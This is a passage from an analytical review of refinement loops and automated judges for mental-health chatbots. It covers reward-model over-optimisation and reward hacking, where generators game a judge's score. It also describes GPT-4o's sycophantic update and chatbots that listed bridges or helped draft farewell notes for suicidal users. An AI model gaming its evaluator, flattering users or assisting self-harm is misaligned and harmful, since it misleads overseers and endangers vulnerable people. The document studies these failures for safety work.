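In the treatment-planning study, physicians compared plans for 35 published cases without knowing who or what wrote them. They ranked the loop's plan first in 23 cases, DeepSeek-R1's single plan first in 9 and the original physician's plan first in 3. Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 23 to 9, so the loop probably improved on its own generator. The original physicians' low ranking is less meaningful because the study's criteria include completeness, and Li and colleagues explain that real treatment notes often leave out decision rules and monitoring steps to save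 time.

Feedback can also come from human experts instead of a learned evaluator. Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Support Framework for Quality Assurance and Enhancement of Therapeutic Artificial Intelligence*, describe EvaluationPlus, which revises the chatbot itself rather than individual replies. Two licensed psychologists read conversations with a Korean-English chatbot and identified its weaknesses. Three language models proposed remedies, and a psychologist chose between conflicting proposals. After three cycles, the chatbot asked more questions and its replies were 45% shorter.

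Fifteen graduate students tried both versions and gave them average scores of 5.40 and 7.63 out of 10. The team excluded a sixteenth student whose comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. Including that student lowers the gain from 2.23 points to about 1.64 and the standardised effect size from 0.88 to 0.49. The students chose which version to try first, so the order may have affected their scores.

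A psychologist who had not taken part in the diagnosis compared the two versions blind in four scenarios. The revised version scored 76 points in total and the original scored 65. The revised version scored higher in the crisis scenario (21 to 14) but lower in the one about academic stress (15 to 21). The students found the revised crisis reply professional but dismissive, although the psychologist had given it full marks. Even feedback from clinicians can therefore improve one kind of conversation while making another worse, or produce replies that an expert approves of but users dislike.

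Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the same rubric guided the diagnosis, the changes and the final ratings. TheraAgent's test has this weakness too. A clinician who scores seven criteria will notice improvements on them, but may have nowhere to record that a reply has become formulaic.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet compared refinement loops with and without a learned evaluator using the same amount of computation for each and blind clinician ratings of the drafts after every round. Comparing four versions of the loop, all starting from the same first draft, would separate the main explanations for an improvement.

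| Version | What happens in each round | Draft that clinicians rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The evaluator scores, the critic and coach advise, and the generator revises | Highest-scoring so far |
| Revision alone | The critic and coach use the written rubric but see no scores | Latest |
| Selection alone | The generator writes new drafts from scratch, without feedback | Highest-scoring so far |
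| Redrafting | The generator writes one new draft from scratch | Latest |

Redrafting shows how much weak drafts improve by chance alone. The difference between the full loop and revision alone measures the evaluator's contribution, and the difference between the full loop and selection alone shows whether feedback adds anything to picking the best draft. The full loop, revision alone and selection alone should use the same amount of computation for each message. To match the full loop, revision alone could use longer critiques in place of scoring, and selection alone could generate more drafts.

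The messages should be a random sample, so that regression to the mean does not inflate the average gain. A separate set of messages with unsafe first drafts would test whether the loop repairs dangerous replies, and that set should contain many more than three messages.

An evaluator's score cannot show when real improvement stops. Kim and colleagues followed conversations through four rounds of revision, and the share that passed their quality threshold rose from 69.0% to 77.3%, 83.9%, 86.7% and 87.8%. But the same judge scored every round, and the share included any conversation that had already passed, so it could not fall. When the team read the later revisions, they found increasingly generic phrasing and little real improvement. If clinicians rated each round, their ratings could show whether the second revision was still worth making.

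*PsyEvo* (2026) offers a workable model for blinding. Three experts independently scored counselling sessions from three chatbots, matched by case and stage of counselling. The rating platform gave the chatbots random labels and screen positions, but kept each chatbot's label the same throughout a case. In a test of revision, labels should change with every draft, or clinicians might work out which version keeps improving. Clinicians could also be asked to guess which drafts were revisions, to check whether the blinding worked.

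The experiment would not have to be very large. The TheraAgent results suggest that the difference between two ratings for the same message has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on criteria such as informativeness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two versions, the test would need about

(2.8 × 1.1 / 0.2)² ≈ 240 messages

Each message would have 13 replies (one first draft and three rounds of four versions), or 3,120 in all. If three clinicians rated every reply, they would make about 9,400 assessments, slightly fewer than the 10,000 replies that experts scored for Badawi and colleagues. If revision alone scored as well as the full loop, developers could leave out the evaluator and give the rubric to the critic and coach.

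## What happens when the evaluator's score becomes the target

In over-optimisation, the evaluator's score keeps rising after experts' ratings have stopped rising. This would violate premise 4, that the evaluator remains accurate on the drafts the loop produces. If a feature of a text raises its score without making the text better, the final drafts will contain more of that feature than the replies the developer used to test the evaluator. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

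Random error alone only inflates the score. In the earlier example of choosing among eight drafts, quality still rose, though less than the score, and more drafts would have raised it further. For quality to fall, the evaluator's errors have to get worse on unusual drafts. For example, an evaluator trained on ordinary replies, most of them too vague, might learn that more advice is better and then give top marks to a reply with fifteen suggestions.

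### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised responses against a small model's score and had the large model score the results. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score (the "true" reward) followed a simple curve:

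true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen responses differ from those the generator normally writes. For the best of n drafts, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast true reward rises at the start, and b sets how quickly errors in the score reduce the gain. True reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b.

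The next table uses invented constants, with a = 1 throughout, to show how strongly the safe number of drafts depends on the evaluator.

| Drafts | d | True gain if b = 0.2 | True gain if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling b moves the peak from about 1,400 drafts to about 12. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it also fit the results of a later test with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

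A loop that picks from eight drafts is probably on the rising part of the curve unless its evaluator is poor. A revision is harder to place on the curve because the formula for the best of n drafts gives no value of d for it. A single revision may move further from ordinary replies than a choice among many drafts does, since a generator given feedback can write a reply it would almost never have written otherwise.

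Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall in true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the form of curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), also fits methods that train the generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

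The effect of the amount of training data was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, the simplified form √(log M) described the effect of data very well.

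In the simplified formula, the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it grows slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by only about 15%. Once an evaluator works at all, paying clinicians for more ratings of the same sort therefore gives a modest benefit.

### Essays that scored higher and read no better

Those studies all used a model as the source of truth. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used human ratings instead, and they studied a refinement loop in which the generator's weights stay fixed. For each of 23 college application essays, one copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and another copy revised it, for five rounds. Both copies were GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. Three people rated each version using the same rubric as the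 scoring model, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Human ratings kept improving along with the judge's only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, they stalled after one round or dropped towards the end.

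In a sample run, small edits were enough to raise the score. The essay is about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. GPT-3.5's first revision mostly rephrased sentences, and the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second revision reworded the opening and added two general sentences about leadership to the ending, and the score rose to 9. The third revision appears identical to the second, but the judge lowered the score to 7.

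Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so using GPT-3.5 as a judge does not by itself explain the inflation. When the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

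According to the team, shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. A simpler explanation is that a judge is biased toward finding improvement after reading its own criticism and a revision written in response. If so, a judge with three rounds of history should inflate its scores whatever the writer sees, which doesn't fit the results well. But each condition had only 23 essays, so a gap that wasn't statistically significant could still be real.

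GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later drafts were rising. This could be because better writers exploit a judge less, or because it is harder to exploit a better judge. Gao and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because their larger generators gained less from optimisation but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

TheraJudge also scores each draft without the history, which may have protected it from over-optimisation. The clinician rated TheraAgent's replies higher after up to eight rounds, so any over-optimisation did not cancel the gain. It may still have made the later rounds useless.

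### Current models and detailed rubrics

Newer models have not removed the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into web code, judged its own output and revised it seven times. A program measured the true accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and more tables got worse (42%) than better (24%). On 272 tables from other documents, accuracy hardly changed.

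Choosing the best of the eight versions of each financial table would have raised accuracy by 0.019. Choosing by the judge's score lowered accuracy by at least 0.006, partly because the judge often gave different versions the same score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus did no better as judges on a subset of 75 tables, where their choices were also worse on average than the first version.

When Kim removed the judge's feedback and only asked the generator to improve its answer, accuracy fell by the same amount. The losses therefore came from rewriting rather than from optimising for the score, so this is not quite over-optimisation, but the judge did not detect them. Revision may be less dangerous for counselling replies, which have no single correct structure to break, but a judge that misses small losses would be just as unhelpful there.

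The clearest recent evidence of over-optimisation comes from training, where a generator can adapt to a judge over hundreds of updates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results, but its scores were not used in training.

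With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the credits the generator had just started to earn on individual criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

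Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

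Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason for this. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or things to avoid. It's easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, and no people compared the answers, so the panel's preferences may differ from people's. But the same problem could easily arise in counselling. A rubric that gives marks for guidance, information and empathy has no obvious way to penalise a reply for spreading them over six paragraphs when the user needed one question.

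### Empathy, skill and safety

A developer who optimises one quality can also neglect another. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems, 63% of whom put empathy first. The team trained one model on empathy preferences alone and others on empathy and safety together, then used 600 questions to compare these with a merged model, a model trained by imitation, an untrained model and GPT-4o.

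| Model | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Trained on empathy and safety (best method) | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on empathy and safety (simpler method) | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merged from separately trained models | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Trained by imitation, for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |

The safety win rate of 47.8% is the share of comparisons with the other six models that the empathy-only model won, as judged by a language model playing 50 different patients. It is not the share of replies that were safe. The empathy-only model still ranked above both the untrained model and GPT-4o for safety. By this measure, optimising empathy alone didn't make the model less safe than before, but it gave up much of the available improvement in safety.

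Adding criteria can also dilute the most important one. When the team trained models on four or five therapeutic qualities plus safety, their safety win rates were 52–54%, against 47% for the untrained model, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer could give safety more weight or require every reply to meet a minimum safety standard, whatever its other scores.

Blinded clinicians preferred one of these broader models to the untrained model on every criterion. They did not compare it with the empathy-only model, so only the language model's judgement supports the trade-off in the table. That judge matched the clinicians' majority on 72% of safety comparisons with a clear winner, while a single clinician matched the other clinicians on 80%. For overall preference it matched the majority on 70%, but it chose the trained model every time, so that figure is just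 how often the majority preferred the trained model.

TherapyGym, by Huang and colleagues, tests premise 4 more directly, because clinicians rated the conversations after training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model talked to simulated patients, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each conversation on skills from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as setting an agenda and agreeing on homework. The reward was the sum of the skill scores minus a penalty for each of four safety failures. The team left out two of the eleven skills because experts had agreed too little about them.

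| | Skill, clinicians | Skill, judge | Safety failures, clinicians | Safety failures, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Skill scores run from 0 to 1, and the failure rate is an average over the four types. The clinicians saw as much improvement in skill as the judge did, so the judge's score was still informative after the generator had trained against it. This is encouraging, since the judge's scores correlated at only 0.56 with clinicians' scores on earlier conversations. However, the untrained model was very weak, and a rough evaluator may be able to guide a model from 0.10 to 0.60 but not much further.

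The judge flagged fewer safety failures than the clinicians did, but the sample looks very small. The rate for each type of failure is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests ten conversations per version. If so, the clinicians found eight failures after training and the judge found five.

The team also trained a version without the safety penalty. By the judge's count, its failure rate was 0.43, compared with 0.38 before training and 0.13 with the penalty. Huang and colleagues think the model gamed the skill scores in ways that made it less safe. With so few conversations, 0.43 and 0.38 are practically the same, so a more cautious conclusion is that training for skill alone did not improve safety. The penalty did not reduce skill, since the version trained with it scored slightly higher.

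### What reduces over-optimisation

Many systems, including TheraAgent, use different model families for the generator and the judge as a precaution, on the reasoning that two copies of one model share blind spots. Pan and colleagues proposed this explanation but never tested a mixed pair. Mahmoud and colleagues paired a Qwen generator with OpenAI judges, and the weaker judge was still easy to exploit. Using different families may help with favouritism towards familiar phrasing, but the evidence that it prevents over-optimisation is weak.

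The evidence for using a more accurate judge is stronger. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training. But both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, so a better judge mainly makes fewer of them.

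Several judges can also be harder to exploit than one, particularly if the system uses the lowest of their scores, so that a draft has to score well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. These methods can't correct errors that all the judges share.

Developers can vary the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at every training step, so that no criterion was a constant target. The generator was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores.

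| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% of criteria removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% of criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ending training at the peak would have helped more, since even the full rubric's peak was higher than any score late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, which would suit a rubric that rewards only what a reply contains.

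Early stopping takes little effort, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the score being optimized doesn't show this. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini's score reached 72% and was still climbing long after Claude's had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They measured the probability the generator assigned to a set of rubric-guided answers, with and without the rubric in its prompt. The two probabilities grew closer while the answers were improving, and this trend stalled or reversed at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The signal depends on changes in the generator's weights, so developers can't use it to decide when a refinement loop should stop revising a reply.

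In a revision loop, the nearest equivalents are a small limit on rounds and a rule against revising good drafts. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), in which human experts wrote the critiques, recommends refining only responses whose estimated quality is too low to use. This is sensible but depends on a good estimate of quality. Kim tried accepting a revision only if it beat the current version's score by a set margin, but none of the margins tested improved on the first version in both sets of tables.

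A judge kept out of the loop can reveal over-optimisation, as Claude and the three-model panel did. It should not see earlier drafts or feedback, because Pan and colleagues' judge stayed much closer to human judgements without them. If a developer uses the outside judge to choose the final draft for every user, the system also selects for that judge's errors, and the judge is no longer an independent check. Using it occasionally to set the number of rounds selects for those errors much less strongly. It may still miss the same problems as the judge in the loop, so clinicians also need to rate a sample of final drafts.

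Retraining the evaluator on clinicians' ratings of those final drafts can also help. It addresses the cause of the problem because the evaluator learns from the kind of text it now has to judge. In simulations where a model supplied the ratings treated as correct, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds of retraining. The benefit began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

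Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert time this takes. Their basic procedure has three steps:

1. Train the generator against a cheap judge until an expert's scores start to fall.
2. Stop, and have the expert write detailed feedback on fresh outputs.
3. Update the judge with that feedback and resume training.

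The "experts" were stronger language models. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, the researchers also trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each of the other methods achieved with fewer assessments.

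| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never updated, training stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Judge's prompt updated | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge retrained on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the evaluator worked much better than rewriting its prompt. For the experiment plans, an updated prompt was no better than the original. Even for stories, most of the benefit came from the first update, and the team found over-optimisation difficult to undo. This favours updating the evaluator before quality has fallen very far.

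The written feedback also mattered. Training against a judge that had learned only from the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, although that judge had as much data as the version that worked best for stories. A judge that learned from the written comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. If this holds for clinicians, a few sentences on what is wrong with a reply could be more useful to a judge like TheraJudge, which learned only from ratings, than another set of ratings from 1 to 5.

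Clinicians would probably be harder to learn from than Claude. Psychiatrists can disagree about what a good reply is, whereas Opus 4.1's scores varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100 when it assessed the same story repeatedly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks very different from counselling. Their retraining schedule that needed the fewest assessments used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 for each update. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours of a clinician's time and then 125 hours per update. A refinement loop might need fewer assessments, because its generator's weights stay fixed and each conversation starts afresh, so the generator can't adapt to the evaluator's mistakes from one user to the next.

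## Risks in conversations where a bad answer can cause harm

The argument for refinement loops assumes (premise 5) that higher-rated text is better for the reader. When the reader is in crisis, this assumption can fail with little effect on average ratings, because the harmful reply may be one in a thousand or the harm may come from a series of replies that each look acceptable. Relying on an automated judge adds to the danger because a judge that misses a warning sign will miss it in every conversation it scores, whereas a clinician who misses the same sign endangers only the people on one caseload.

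### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. A judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

The judge misses 100 unsafe replies, and only 900 of its 20,880 flags, about 4%, are right. In general,

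share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of replies that are unsafe, s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate. When π is small, f matters far more than s. A judge that caught every unsafe reply would still be right in only 5% of its flags, whereas halving the false alarms would raise the figure to 8%.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the flags are used. If a clinician spends five minutes on each flag, the review takes 1,740 hours and turns up one unsafe reply for every 23 flags. In a refinement loop, the 19,980 false alarms cause unnecessary revisions, which take little compute but can do harm. If revision made 1% of those safe replies unsafe, the loop would create about 200 unsafe replies while repairing at most 900.

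Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Even if none of TheraAgent's 267 final drafts was unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies could be as high as 1.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an unsafe reply, and below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. These figures assume that the test messages are a random sample of what users send and that raters recognise a failure when they see one. The second assumption is weakest for replies on suicide and self-harm, where failures matter most, because psychiatrists disagree most about those replies.

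### Harm that builds over a conversation

Some replies are dangerous only because of what the user wrote earlier. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, mentions a published test in which GPT-4o listed tall bridges to someone who had just lost a job. A judge given only the question about bridges would rate the answer accurate and relevant. TheraJudge, which was trained on single exchanges, would have the same problem.

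Giving the judge the whole conversation helps only if the judge can still pick out the important parts. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians decided whether each statement did. The models' F1 scores fell in every model family as the conversations grew longer. The clinicians' average F1 score was 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and 200 turns in.

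Even after the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the earlier conversation affected the scores more than its length did, and scores fell most when that content was adversarial. Restating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy transcripts but only 38% in adversarial ones. Developers can easily repeat the rubric just before the reply to be scored, but they should still test the judge on conversations as long as real ones.

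This experiment concerned a single statement that is either alarming or not, but harm that develops gradually may involve no such statement. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicide risk, contrary to good clinical practice. A judge that scored each reply alone could miss this change.

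Tests with human-written conversations have found a similar weakness. Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly. Mpathic sells this kind of testing to AI companies, so it has an interest in results that show a need for more testing.

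### Current chatbots and people in crisis

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest independent test of newer models. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants, released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The variants held more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user connect with other people.

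More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users with human labelling, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use of ChatGPT and Claude. According to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), the companies scanned a week of chats and sent patterns rather than conversations. Transluce can use these patterns to check whether the simulated users resemble real ones, but it needs the human labels to check whether the judges score correctly. The judges' agreement with human labellers probably varies between a plain behaviour, such as endorsing suicide, and an exploratory one. Transluce has released the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so other clinicians can check a sample.

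Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these figures are not rates for ordinary users. The comparison between models is more reliable because Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users. However, it could test the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used.

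Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models would still help with creative writing whose details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes to relatives. This is particularly dangerous in a refinement loop, because an evaluator could give a farewell letter high marks for relevance, empathy and helpfulness. If the evaluator failed to mark the letter down for safety, the coach would suggest ways to make it more moving in each round, even though the system should not have written it.

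Another persistent failure is recognising distress without acting on it. In October 2026, Scale Labs published DistressBench, a set of 718 clinician-written conversations covering 23 subcategories of suicide and self-harm, with rubrics by licensed clinicians. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that Scale tested 25 models, and that in about 35% of conversations the model recognised the danger but did not refer the user to a resource such as a hotline. The 35% is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline says. Referrals also became less likely as conversations went on.

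The DistressBench and Transluce results are compatible, since a model can refer users more often than its predecessors did and still fail to do so a third of the time. Newer versions also don't always do better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, muse-spark-1.2 leads with 88.4 and the later muse-spark-1.3 has 84.9, each with a margin of error of about 0.9. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety result for one version of a generator holds for the next.

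A missing referral is among the easiest faults for a refinement loop to repair, because prompted judges can reliably check whether a reply suggests professional help and a generator can easily add a phone number. It is harder to judge whether the referral helps, since the reply doesn't show whether the user called. Voss cites Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, who notes that it is uncertain who follows through on a referral and whether the handoff to human support works.

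### Ratings and outcomes

A randomised trial measures what happens to the people who use a chatbot. The best-known trial in this field tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built from their own training data on good practice in psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

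The next table compares this trial with the clinician's ratings of TheraAgent. The last row applies the earlier formula, assuming half of the 210 adults used Therabot.

| | TheraAgent ratings | Therabot trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the study measured | Quality of single replies | Users' symptoms |
| Compared with | The first draft | A waiting list |
| Size | 267 messages | 210 adults |
| Average change | +0.43 points out of 5 | Depressive symptoms down 51%, anxiety down 31%, eating concerns down 19% |
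| Highest failure rate compatible with seeing none | 1.1% of replies | 2.8% of users |

The symptom figures, from Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), are average reductions among Therabot users, so they overstate the benefit over waiting if people on the waiting list also improved. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of Therabot's advice from the effect of regular attention or expecting to get better. That would require a comparison with another chatbot or activity that takes up as much of the user's time.

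Even so, only a randomized trial like this can show that a chatbot relieves depression. Some users would have recovered anyway, but random assignment accounts for this because the two groups should otherwise recover at the same rate.

A trial has weaknesses that ratings don't share. It tests the whole chatbot, so it can't show which replies helped, and a developer who later changes the chatbot can't be sure the benefit remains. It is also too small to detect rare harm. The Therabot researchers caution that generative AI can become dangerous to users in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

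To test premise 5 for a refinement loop, researchers could randomly assign users to the same chatbot with or without the loop, and measure symptoms some weeks later. Detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations with a probability of 80% would take about

2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 390 people in each group

That is several times the size of the Therabot trial, which compared a chatbot with a waiting list, because the two versions would probably differ much less. If clinicians also rated a sample of the replies, the researchers could check whether users who received better-rated replies improved more. This link would not prove that better replies caused the improvement, since people with milder problems may both receive better replies and recover faster.

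SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in which Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots based on language models. They catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that nobody yet knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o received good ratings but had bad effects in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

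OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

A user gives a thumbs-up within moments of reading a reply, so it may not be closer to premise 5 than a clinician's score, even though it comes from the person who has to live with the advice. Someone furious with their sister may approve of a reply that takes their side, act on it, and regret it a week later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

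The tests before release had the same limitation. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that guided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the chatbot. These measures resemble the signal that the update had added to training, so they were not an independent check, and a model that had learned to please users was likely to score well on them.

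Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The metrics were positive, and the company chose to release the update despite these reports. It has since called this the wrong decision and said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add evaluations for sycophancy.

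The episode involved training on users' ratings, but a refinement loop with a clinical evaluator could fail in a similar way. TheraJudge's seven criteria include empathy and understanding, but none specifically measures whether a reply agrees with something it should question. A reply that endorses a user's hopelessness in warm and accurate language could score well on most of them. The loop would also score every reply, and a team that sees its scores rising may find it easier to dismiss a clinician who feels that something is wrong.

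### The case for automated evaluation

Most chatbot replies would otherwise go unchecked, so for those replies an imperfect judge should be compared with no checking at all. In the example with a million replies, the judge reduces the number of unsafe ones from 1,000 to 100 if every revision of a flagged unsafe reply succeeds and no revision does damage. There are too few clinicians to achieve that reduction by hand.

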